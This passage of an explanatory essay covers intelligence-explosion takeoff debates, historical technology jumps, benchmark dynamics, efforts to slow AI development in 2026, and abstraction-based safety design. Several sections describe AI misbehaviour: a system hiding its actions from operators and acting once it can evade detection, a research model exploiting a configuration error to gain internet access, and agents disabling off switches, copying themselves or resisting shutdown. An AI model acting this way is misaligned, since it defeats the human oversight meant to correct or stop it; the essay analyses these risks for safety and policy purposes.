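A smooth curve also scores zero, however steep it is. Suppose that in January, AI systems do 1 percent as much research as all human researchers, and that this amount triples every month. In March they do 9 percent as much, and governments start negotiating a response. If the talks take six months, AI systems will be doing about 66 times as much research as humans when the talks end. The agreement would come too late, even though growth followed the trend every month.

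A long period without progress can also follow a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the Pyramid of Djoser. The tallest structures had grown from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years before the Egyptians built this pyramid, which was 62.5 metres tall. Within about a century they had built one of 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

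### The case for a jump

The best-known debate over whether the change would be sudden was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange as a book. "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a sudden change. One was self-improvement. He also thought that a single missing insight might separate an unimpressive system from a generally intelligent one, and that there might be a threshold close to human ability. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives his evidence for the threshold, which is that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of our DNA but have nothing like our abilities. He thought this weakly suggested that general intelligence resembles "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is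 added". The first project to reach general intelligence could then pull far ahead of the others, because its system would be improving itself while theirs still depended on people.

Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations, most of which spread. Projects copy one another, hire one another's staff and buy tools that they can't build as well themselves. A team with one excellent idea would still need thousands of ordinary ones from elsewhere, so it would be unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Hanson still expected a rapid change. He thought people would learn to emulate brains in software, and that cheap copies of human minds would quickly transform the economy, but he expected this to involve many firms rather than a single machine.

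Large language models only partly fit each view. One general training method gave them abilities in many subjects at once, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view, but they improved over several years at several competing companies, which is closer to Hanson's. Hanson's argument depends on innovations spreading, though, and AI companies now keep many of theirs secret. Anthropic withheld details from METR's public report partly because they might help other developers go faster.

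A later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the original scenario as a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. It also challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name a bottleneck that would take a long time to remove, instead of answering for each ingredient in turn that something else would hold progress back. That demand is fair. Computing power is a good answer for present methods, since the best models need enormous training runs, but it would be a poor one if somebody found a method that needed far fewer chips.

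*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) gives another reason to expect a gradual change, which is that AI will not match people at every part of AI research at once. By the essay's rough estimate, automating half of the tasks is like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 percent is like having ten times as many. By the same arithmetic, going from 90 to 99 percent would multiply the effective workforce by ten again. A steady rise in automation could therefore have most of its effect near the end, which gives some support to the case for a sudden change. According to the essay, a shortage of chips for experiments is likely to limit this effect.

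### Christiano's test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to make the disagreement testable in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

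Christiano argues mainly that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly less intelligent one, which should already be able to transform the economy. He thinks we can learn little about AI from the example of chimpanzees because evolution wasn't selecting them for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, and technology tends to improve more smoothly in the qualities people are working on.

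Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay online in September 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that an advance nearly always has precursors, but denied that they must have almost as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at 20 percent of the speed of their successful aeroplane. He also argued that the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. A fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans abilities in many new areas at once, so a small change to an AI design might do the same.

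He also argues that a small gain in ability could completely change a system's behaviour by changing its incentives. A system that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. If it could hide everything, it might act. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from smaller accidents first, though the argument assumes that the system has goals of its own and understands its situation.

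Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and slow adoption would keep early AI from affecting economic growth. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months. He therefore expected growth to stay around 5 percent a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. If he is right about adoption, a takeoff could count as sudden under Christiano's test even though the AI had improved gradually for years.

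The test can also give different results for two equally smooth curves. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical case in which AI output triples every year and is added to human output. The table shows this case, with human output growing by 3 percent a year and reaching 100 in year 0.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
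| −4 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | – |
| −3 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 6% |
| −2 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 11% |
| −1 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 403 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years before year 0 and doubles again in the year after it. Christiano would call this takeoff slow, even though AI goes from about 1 percent of the economy to half of it in those four years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, total output would grow by only about 67 percent in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The takeoff would then count as fast, although growth would still be continuous.

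In Christiano's pattern, before world output first doubles in a given number of years, it has already doubled in four times as many. Kokotajlo looked for exceptions in history and found two apparent ones. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and there was probably another exception between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. No doubling in the five thousand years since has broken the pattern, even during the Industrial Revolution. The estimates for the earliest periods are very rough, but farming may be one of the few changes comparable to advanced AI.

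### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of particular technologies. Its researchers collected around ninety suggestions, some through a bounty and some by searching online for graphs with abrupt rises. They kept those they could find data for, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas. They calculated the size of each departure from trend, and called the discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure surprising.

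They found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused them.

| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
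| The Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

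About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but this is probably an overestimate for technology in general because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies from a different list and guesses that about 4 of the 50 (8 percent) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. The essay suggests that even this may be too high. Both figures also cover long histories, and AI Impacts found an average of only one large, robust discontinuity per trend every thousand years.

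The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, also depends on which curve the researchers chose to extend. Grace reports that the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbolic growth did not continue. By many measures, no one built a bigger ship for forty years.

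Several of these jumps happened when one quality crossed a threshold and gradual progress in another began to count. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, only about six years ahead of the trend for ocean liners, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record. When their range became long enough, all of that improvement counted at once. Something similar could happen if AI systems became quick and knowledgeable researchers but made too many mistakes to finish a project alone. A modest gain in reliability might then have a sudden effect. Grace suggests that people watching rockets could have predicted the jump in missile speed, so a jump of this kind need not surprise everyone.

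The study included two trends in AI and found no substantial discontinuity in either. The best chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and helped start the deep-learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although that trend was only two years long. As evidence for sudden change, Yudkowsky cites the Go program AlphaGo, which he says broke the trend in that game with little new technology.

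Ten years is a demanding standard for a field as fast-moving as AI. Something that doubles every year would have to improve a thousandfold overnight to meet it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points, about eight times the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The historical study would not record a jump of two years' progress, but such a jump could still leave a government badly unprepared. The base rate is therefore a good reason to doubt that enormous jumps are normal, but it's little help in judging the likelihood of the smaller ones that might matter in AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the specific arguments for a jump uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

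Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

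### Whether progress has already accelerated

Something like this may have happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and one for WeirdML V2, a coding test. Epoch AI put the time horizons on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely, so they judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the early results, measured its errors on the later ones, then added one more result to the early group and repeated. Their main measure was the error over the following six months.

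Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, the curve that did best was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as older models. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't been training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only one year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models.

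Two straight lines describe a pace that changed once, probably because of new training methods and more computing power spent on each answer. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that the pace is still rising, as an explosion would require, because several curves that keep accelerating predicted individual measures almost as well. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but that estimate covers a different period and only one company. Epoch AI also warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, so progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

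### Why one test can leap while the index climbs

Scores on a single benchmark can make progress look much more sudden than this. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5 percent around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent in early September. At its usual pace, the best score on Epoch's index would have risen by only about six points in that time.

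Much of the contrast comes from how tests work. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI used a standard formula that relates a model's ability to its chance of answering a question correctly:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. In the invented table below, a is 0.8, all the questions in a test are equally difficult, and ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next.

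| Ability | Test of difficulty 152 | Test of difficulty 160 | Test of difficulty 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 50% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 156 | 96% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 164 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 4% |
| 168 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 50% |

Scores on each test stay near zero for a while, then jump from 4 to 96 percent, after which the test can no longer measure progress. An index that combines many tests can keep rising steadily because some of them are always in the middle of that jump. Scores on a new test usually start near zero because designers tend to choose tasks that current systems fail.

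Scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this explanation fairly well. If we treat a score as a chance of success, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and about fourfold in the following six weeks. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods, so the models may have improved at a steady rate on this kind of task. Three models from two companies are not much evidence, though, and the rate was very high. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent when the foundation ran it with features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, the information it keeps available as it works.

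A combined index has the opposite weakness and can hide a jump that matters. If a system suddenly became much better at choosing research questions, but only one test in forty measured that ability, the index would barely move. Anyone looking for the start of an explosion would do better to watch measures of AI research as well as the index.

### Telling an explosion from fast progress

Noah Smith doubts that people could distinguish an intelligence explosion from what is already happening. He points out that in about three years AI went from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems that no human mathematician had solved, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He also notes that businesses tend to adopt a technology only once it is useful enough to justify its cost. Its effect on productivity in that line of work is then rapid and soon over, so steady progress in AI could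 produce many small upheavals, each in a different line of work.

This argument is persuasive about how the change would look to someone whose job is affected. A translator whose clients all switch to software in one year has little reason to care if the best model's score was rising in a straight line. But the difference matters a lot to anyone trying to plan. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise 28 points every time lawmakers spend two years passing a law. If the yearly gain starts at 14 points and doubles every year, the score will rise 42 points during the first two years and 168 during the next two.

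## Whether people could decline to let it happen

Governments that see an explosion coming could try to forbid it. Vinge thought they would fail. His 1993 argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage that is too compelling to give up.
2. Laws or customs against such an advance only ensure that someone else gets it first.
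3. So if the singularity can happen, it will.

Vinge claimed that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. The premises don't quite support this. If every government enforced a ban, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a group that hid from all of them. Hiding must have seemed easy in 1993, when Vinge wrote that ordinary computer science departments could carry out several projects that he thought could lead towards superhuman intelligence.

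He still thought people could influence the outcome. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche and that people are free to set the initial conditions, although it may not be clear which nudge is right.

### Whether the advantage is too good to refuse

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) questions whether AI developers are in an arms race, since an advance that ruins whoever makes it gives them no advantage. In her arms race, two players each choose whether to build a weapon at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. In what she calls a "suicide race", both players lose everything if either of them builds. In cases between these two, building brings disaster with some probability. The table shows one player's average result.

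| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the other builds | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If there is no chance of disaster, building is better whatever the other player does. If disaster is certain, holding back is better. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the best choice is to do the same as the other player.

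If p is the chance of disaster, building alone yields 9 − 20p on average, which is positive only when p is below 45 percent. If the other player builds, joining in yields −1 − 10p and holding back yields −10, so joining in is better until p reaches 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player would hold back if sure the other would too.

Grace stresses that she made up the numbers and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of research. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 10, building alone is worthwhile only when the risk of disaster is below about 0.9 percent. Joining in is still worthwhile up to 90 percent, because a player who holds back suffers the other player's disaster anyway. So the worse the disaster, the wider the range of risks at which both players would keep an agreement they could check.

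But the players act on what they believe the risk to be, and some people who build AI believe it is manageable. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor why he would find out in time if he were wrong. The potential financial reward is also enormous. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. Karpf still denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money.

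Karpf's view has some historical support. Grace lists valuable technologies that people appear to have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The first researchers to work with recombinant DNA organised a moratorium, and later followed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. As far as Grace knows, hardly anyone in any country pursues cloning or genetically modifying people, even though doing so might make a country more competitive and governments haven't explicitly coordinated to avoid it.

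Useful technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

These cases are good evidence that profitable or life-saving technologies don't always arrive as fast as they could. They are weaker evidence against Vinge's conclusion, because it sets no date. The ban on strep A trials ended, and a researcher in China edited the genes of babies, though he went to prison for it. Few of Grace's examples would have made their developers as much money, as quickly, as AI does.

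### Whether someone else would get there first

Vinge's second premise requires a rival who can continue the work and whom nobody can hold to the same rule. In 2026, few organisations could continue the work at the frontier. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. The largest training runs also need many scarce, specialised chips, and a data centre full of them is harder to hide than a program on a university computer. An agreement among a handful of companies should therefore be easier to check than the worldwide ban on research that Vinge imagined.

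Checking would still be difficult. An inspector who counts chips doesn't learn what they are computing. Better algorithms also get the same results from fewer chips, so a project too small to attract attention could eventually build a model as good as today's best. Inspectors would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller projects.

Even companies willing to be open have reasons to hold back. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October 2026 Anthropic has given six METR researchers access to new models similar to what its employees have. But thezvi says the companies have not delivered all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A government that suspects its rival of spying would presumably be even more reluctant to grant access.

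Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is Vinge's second premise applied to countries. As thezvi points out, this appears to assume that America or Anthropic would pause alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause that included everyone would be desirable. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, are reasons not to want a pause rather than evidence that one is infeasible.

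According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants the United States to limit its own companies, control chip exports and restrict China's remote access to data centres. Together, these measures could keep Chinese developers from overtaking American ones while the Americans slow down, but they also give China a reason to distrust the proposal. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

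A rival's refusal to slow down is not enough by itself to justify racing. In another of Grace's models, each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of the other side's safety work also makes the rival's system safer. That side's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though this reduces its chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work.

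### Whether a delay would be worth having

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith offers a more moderate version of Vinge's argument. He thinks that sufficiently frightened people could slow AI down but never halt it. If reaching some level of ability sets off an explosion, a slowdown only delays it. Halving the pace, he writes, might move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037.

Halving the pace doubles the time that remains, which gains little if the threshold is near. A stricter limit would gain much more, since at a tenth of the present pace a threshold two years away would be twenty years away. Grace criticises the habit of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all. Smith's essay isn't independent support for the claim that a halt is impossible, because his argument for it is a quotation from Vinge.

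His better objection is that the extra years might not help. In a sudden explosion, he argues, research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) would immediately fall behind, and superintelligent systems would decide for themselves whether to pursue those aims. People would have a few more years with their families and then face the same danger.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is more hopeful about work done before that point. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers much more to study, and he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Whether he or Smith is right depends on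 whether methods that work on today's models would still work on the systems that start an explosion. If they wouldn't, even twenty extra years might not be enough.

A slowdown could also directly target the improvement loop. Amodei proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. The wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period that could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

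The table shows how such a wait would affect the generation time, assuming no useful work on the next model gets done in the meantime.

| Generation time without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days (1.1 times as long) | 270 days (1.5 times) |
| 30 days | 44 days (1.5 times) | 120 days (4 times) |
| 3 days | 17 days (5.7 times) | 93 days (31 times) |

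The wait would delay progress least when progress is already slow and most when the loop is fastest, which is when people would need the time. Like any fixed minimum generation time, it would also rule out a finite-time singularity as long as everyone obeyed it. The rule is therefore a partial answer to Smith, who considers only slowing progress in general or halting it. But four generations a year could still be too many if each brought a large gain. The older model could keep working during the wait, and a company could try to avoid the rule by introducing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable".

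### What governments could prepare

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026 by the AI-governance research organisation GovAI, treats an explosion as something that governments can influence. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain, because limited computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it.

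The first proposal is to let governments see what is happening. Companies would have to report how much of their AI research they have automated, how fast capabilities are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Auditors would supervise the companies from inside.

The paper also recommends ways to constrain an explosion. Governments could set safety requirements for continued development and limit how fast capabilities grow. They could monitor high-stakes experiments, prepare ways to shut them down, and require companies to automate research only in secure environments, such as networks with no outside connection. GovAI recommends that countries share information about incidents, make agreements to slow progress if necessary, and develop in advance the tools to verify those agreements. It also asks governments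 to clarify how military deterrence would apply, so that a country doesn't escalate by mistake.

Other recommendations would prepare society in case an intelligence explosion happens anyway. One is to make emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological threats, mass unemployment and loss of control over AI. Another is to give citizens and courts the means to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI.

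Preparing early is a useful answer to Vinge, because many of these measures would take longer to set up than an explosion might last. The paper also gives a reason for his pessimism. An explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one, so the incentive to race would grow along with the danger. GovAI warns that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke conflict between countries.

### What happened in 2026

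In September, two months after researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments for tools to slow development, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, companies would accept embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek wider agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

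Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too, which suggests that restraint doesn't only help rivals. But admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind would. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies might withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model from the public would do little to prevent runaway self-improvement, because the company could still use that model to build the next one.

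OpenAI did suspend training of its most capable models later that month, after a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after having teams of agents search for ways out of its restricted environments and fixing the flaws they found. OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to continue. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they had not verified the company's repairs by late October.

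Anthropic's delay was longer: it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that no incident prompted this, and that Amodei described his company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

These decisions count against the strongest reading of Vinge's first premise, since two companies in an intense race gave up some speed, and one of them did so without an emergency. But both gave up only a little. Six weeks is about 12 percent of a year, and Anthropic, whose pace METR thought had almost doubled, delayed only one stage of its work. The pauses were also too short to test whether a rival would overtake a company that held back for a year or more. Amodei himself says self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone.

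Governments did less to slow development. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that month that it has no legal force. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help the two countries build trust but doesn't limit what either may develop.

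A binding law remained possible at the end of November. Amodei wanted one that would let regulators block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards, though he proposed no specific thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a stricter bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law on AI development more likely, but Trump could veto it.

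So nobody has yet tested Vinge's second premise, which is about what happens when someone forbids an advance. No government with a leading AI industry has forbidden the development of more capable systems, and the fact that none has tried isn't evidence that a ban would fail. But the premise can become true if enough people in power believe it. If the American and Chinese governments each refuse to slow down because they expect the other to continue, both will continue, even if each would have preferred an agreement to stop.

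## Why a planner cannot aim at what its model leaves out

One option for making a powerful AI system less dangerous might be to leave deliberate gaps in its world model, so that it can't make plans about whatever is missing. The argument for this is correct given its assumptions, but it covers only what the system aims at, and a system can do a great deal of harm without aiming to.

### When a system can ignore something and still decide well

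The formal idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards along the way. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state abstraction as a function

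φ: S → S_φ

which assigns an abstract state φ(s) to every real state s. If φ gives two real states the same abstract state, the system can't tell them apart and has to treat them alike.

Abel's example is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. Each position on a grid has two coordinates, but only the distance along the hallway matters. If the hallway is 5 squares wide and 100 long, dropping the sideways coordinate reduces 500 states to 100, and the best action is still to walk forward. If there were a hole in the floor on the left, the sideways coordinate would matter, and the same abstraction would be bad. Abel measures the damage as value loss, which is how much less reward the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) using only abstract states earns than the best possible policy.

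A strict way to avoid any loss is bisimulation, which *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls model-irrelevance abstraction. It allows φ to merge states s1 and s2 only if, for every action a and every abstract state x,

R(s1, a) = R(s2, a)

P(x given s1, a) = P(x given s2, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, and P is the chance of reaching any real state that φ maps to x. Merged states therefore have the same immediate rewards and the same chance of leading to each x.

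Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, compared bisimulation with four looser standards for merging states. (This is Thomas Walsh, not Toby Walsh, the singularity sceptic.) Each standard in the table allows at least as much merging as the one above it. An action's value is the total reward expected from taking it and then following a given policy.

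| What merged states must have in common | Does planning still find the best policy? |
|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and chances of reaching each abstract state | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

A small example explains the last row. Two doors lead to separate rooms, each with a chest. The best action in both rooms is to open the chest, but one chest holds 100 coins and the other holds 1. Because the best action is the same, φ may merge the rooms. A planner at the doors then predicts the same result from both, so it has no reason to choose the door that leads to the 100 coins.

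*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes a grid world in which an agent can move around, change a colour or advance a counter. An abstraction that preserves the value of every action has to keep the colour and both coordinates of the agent's position. One that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the two coordinates. One that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate, and planning with it gives a worse policy.

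Two real situations are seldom exactly alike, so exact standards often allow very little merging. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, also consider merging states that are merely similar. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If φ merges only states in which the value of each action differs by at most ε, the value loss is at most

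2ε / (1 − γ)²

No system can collect more than 1/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With γ at 0.99, the formula allows a loss of up to 200 when the most a system could collect is 100, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller than this worst case, but a system that plans far ahead needs finer distinctions to get the same guarantee.

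All these results concern reward. If people's welfare has no effect on a system's rewards, an abstraction can leave people out with zero value loss, even if the system injures many of them. And if people can cut off the system's rewards by switching it off, an exact bisimulation has to keep the switch. So the usual standard for a good abstraction can require a system to represent what a safety designer would want to remove. To use abstraction for safety, the designer has to drop some things that affect reward and accept the resulting value loss.

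### The safety argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A planner ranks plans by the outcomes its model predicts.
2. Those predictions contain only the distinctions that φ keeps.
3. So a planner cannot prefer a plan for the sake of an effect that φ erases.

A planner gives two plans the same score if it predicts the same outcomes for both, even if their other effects in the world would differ. The planner at the two doors is an example. Its indifference is a fault if the designer wants it to get the coins, but is intended if the designer wants the chests to have no influence on the planner's choice.

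Suppose a Go program models only the stones, the rules and the result of the game. The operators could stop it from winning by switching the computer off mid-game, but none of the outcomes it predicts includes a shutdown, so it does not plan to prevent one. Its moves might still affect the operators. An exciting game, for example, could keep them watching after they had meant to go home. But the program gives an exciting win and a dull win the same score, so it has no reason to prefer the exciting one. More computing power would let it examine more continuations of the game, but its model would still leave out the operators and the computer.

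Other agents may be able to represent their off switch. *The shutdown problem*, a paper about designing such agents, mentions that they could disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers, or block access to their power source. An agent can plan one of these actions only if its model includes the relevant switch, person, server or power source. The Go program's model includes none of them, so the program's safety doesn't depend on its being obedient or weak.

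The argument is valid, but both premises are hard to satisfy. The first doesn't hold for many AI systems, which don't choose actions by ranking predicted outcomes, or do so only part of the time. The second requires the model to lack the information itself, rather than just a label for it. A system that has learned from human writing may be able to work out what its designers left out.

Removing operators and switches from a model by name achieves little if the model still predicts their effects. Suppose the Go program's designers add a forecast, based on past games, of whether each game will finish. If games with many captures have tended to finish because people stayed to watch, the program will now favour captures and in effect plan to stay switched on.

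### When real results bring the effect back

An invented example shows how this can happen without any such forecast. A Go program can play move A or move B, and its model predicts that each wins 50 percent of games. Against people, move A does win 50 percent, but move B wins 55 percent because it leads to long, complicated fights that tire human players. The model doesn't represent tiredness.

A planner with this model rates the moves equally, but a policy trained on results against people will learn to play B. The policy doesn't need to represent tiredness, or even opponents, because training strengthens whatever won more often. After about 800 games with each move, the difference in win rates would be around twice its standard error, and training can involve millions of games. If developers instead kept a population of programs and copied each in proportion to its wins, an even split between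 A and B would become about 92 percent B after 25 rounds.

It matters less whether a program plans than where its numbers come from.

| How the program chooses | Wins counted for A | Wins counted for B | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with a model built from the rules and games against itself | 50% | 50% | Neither |
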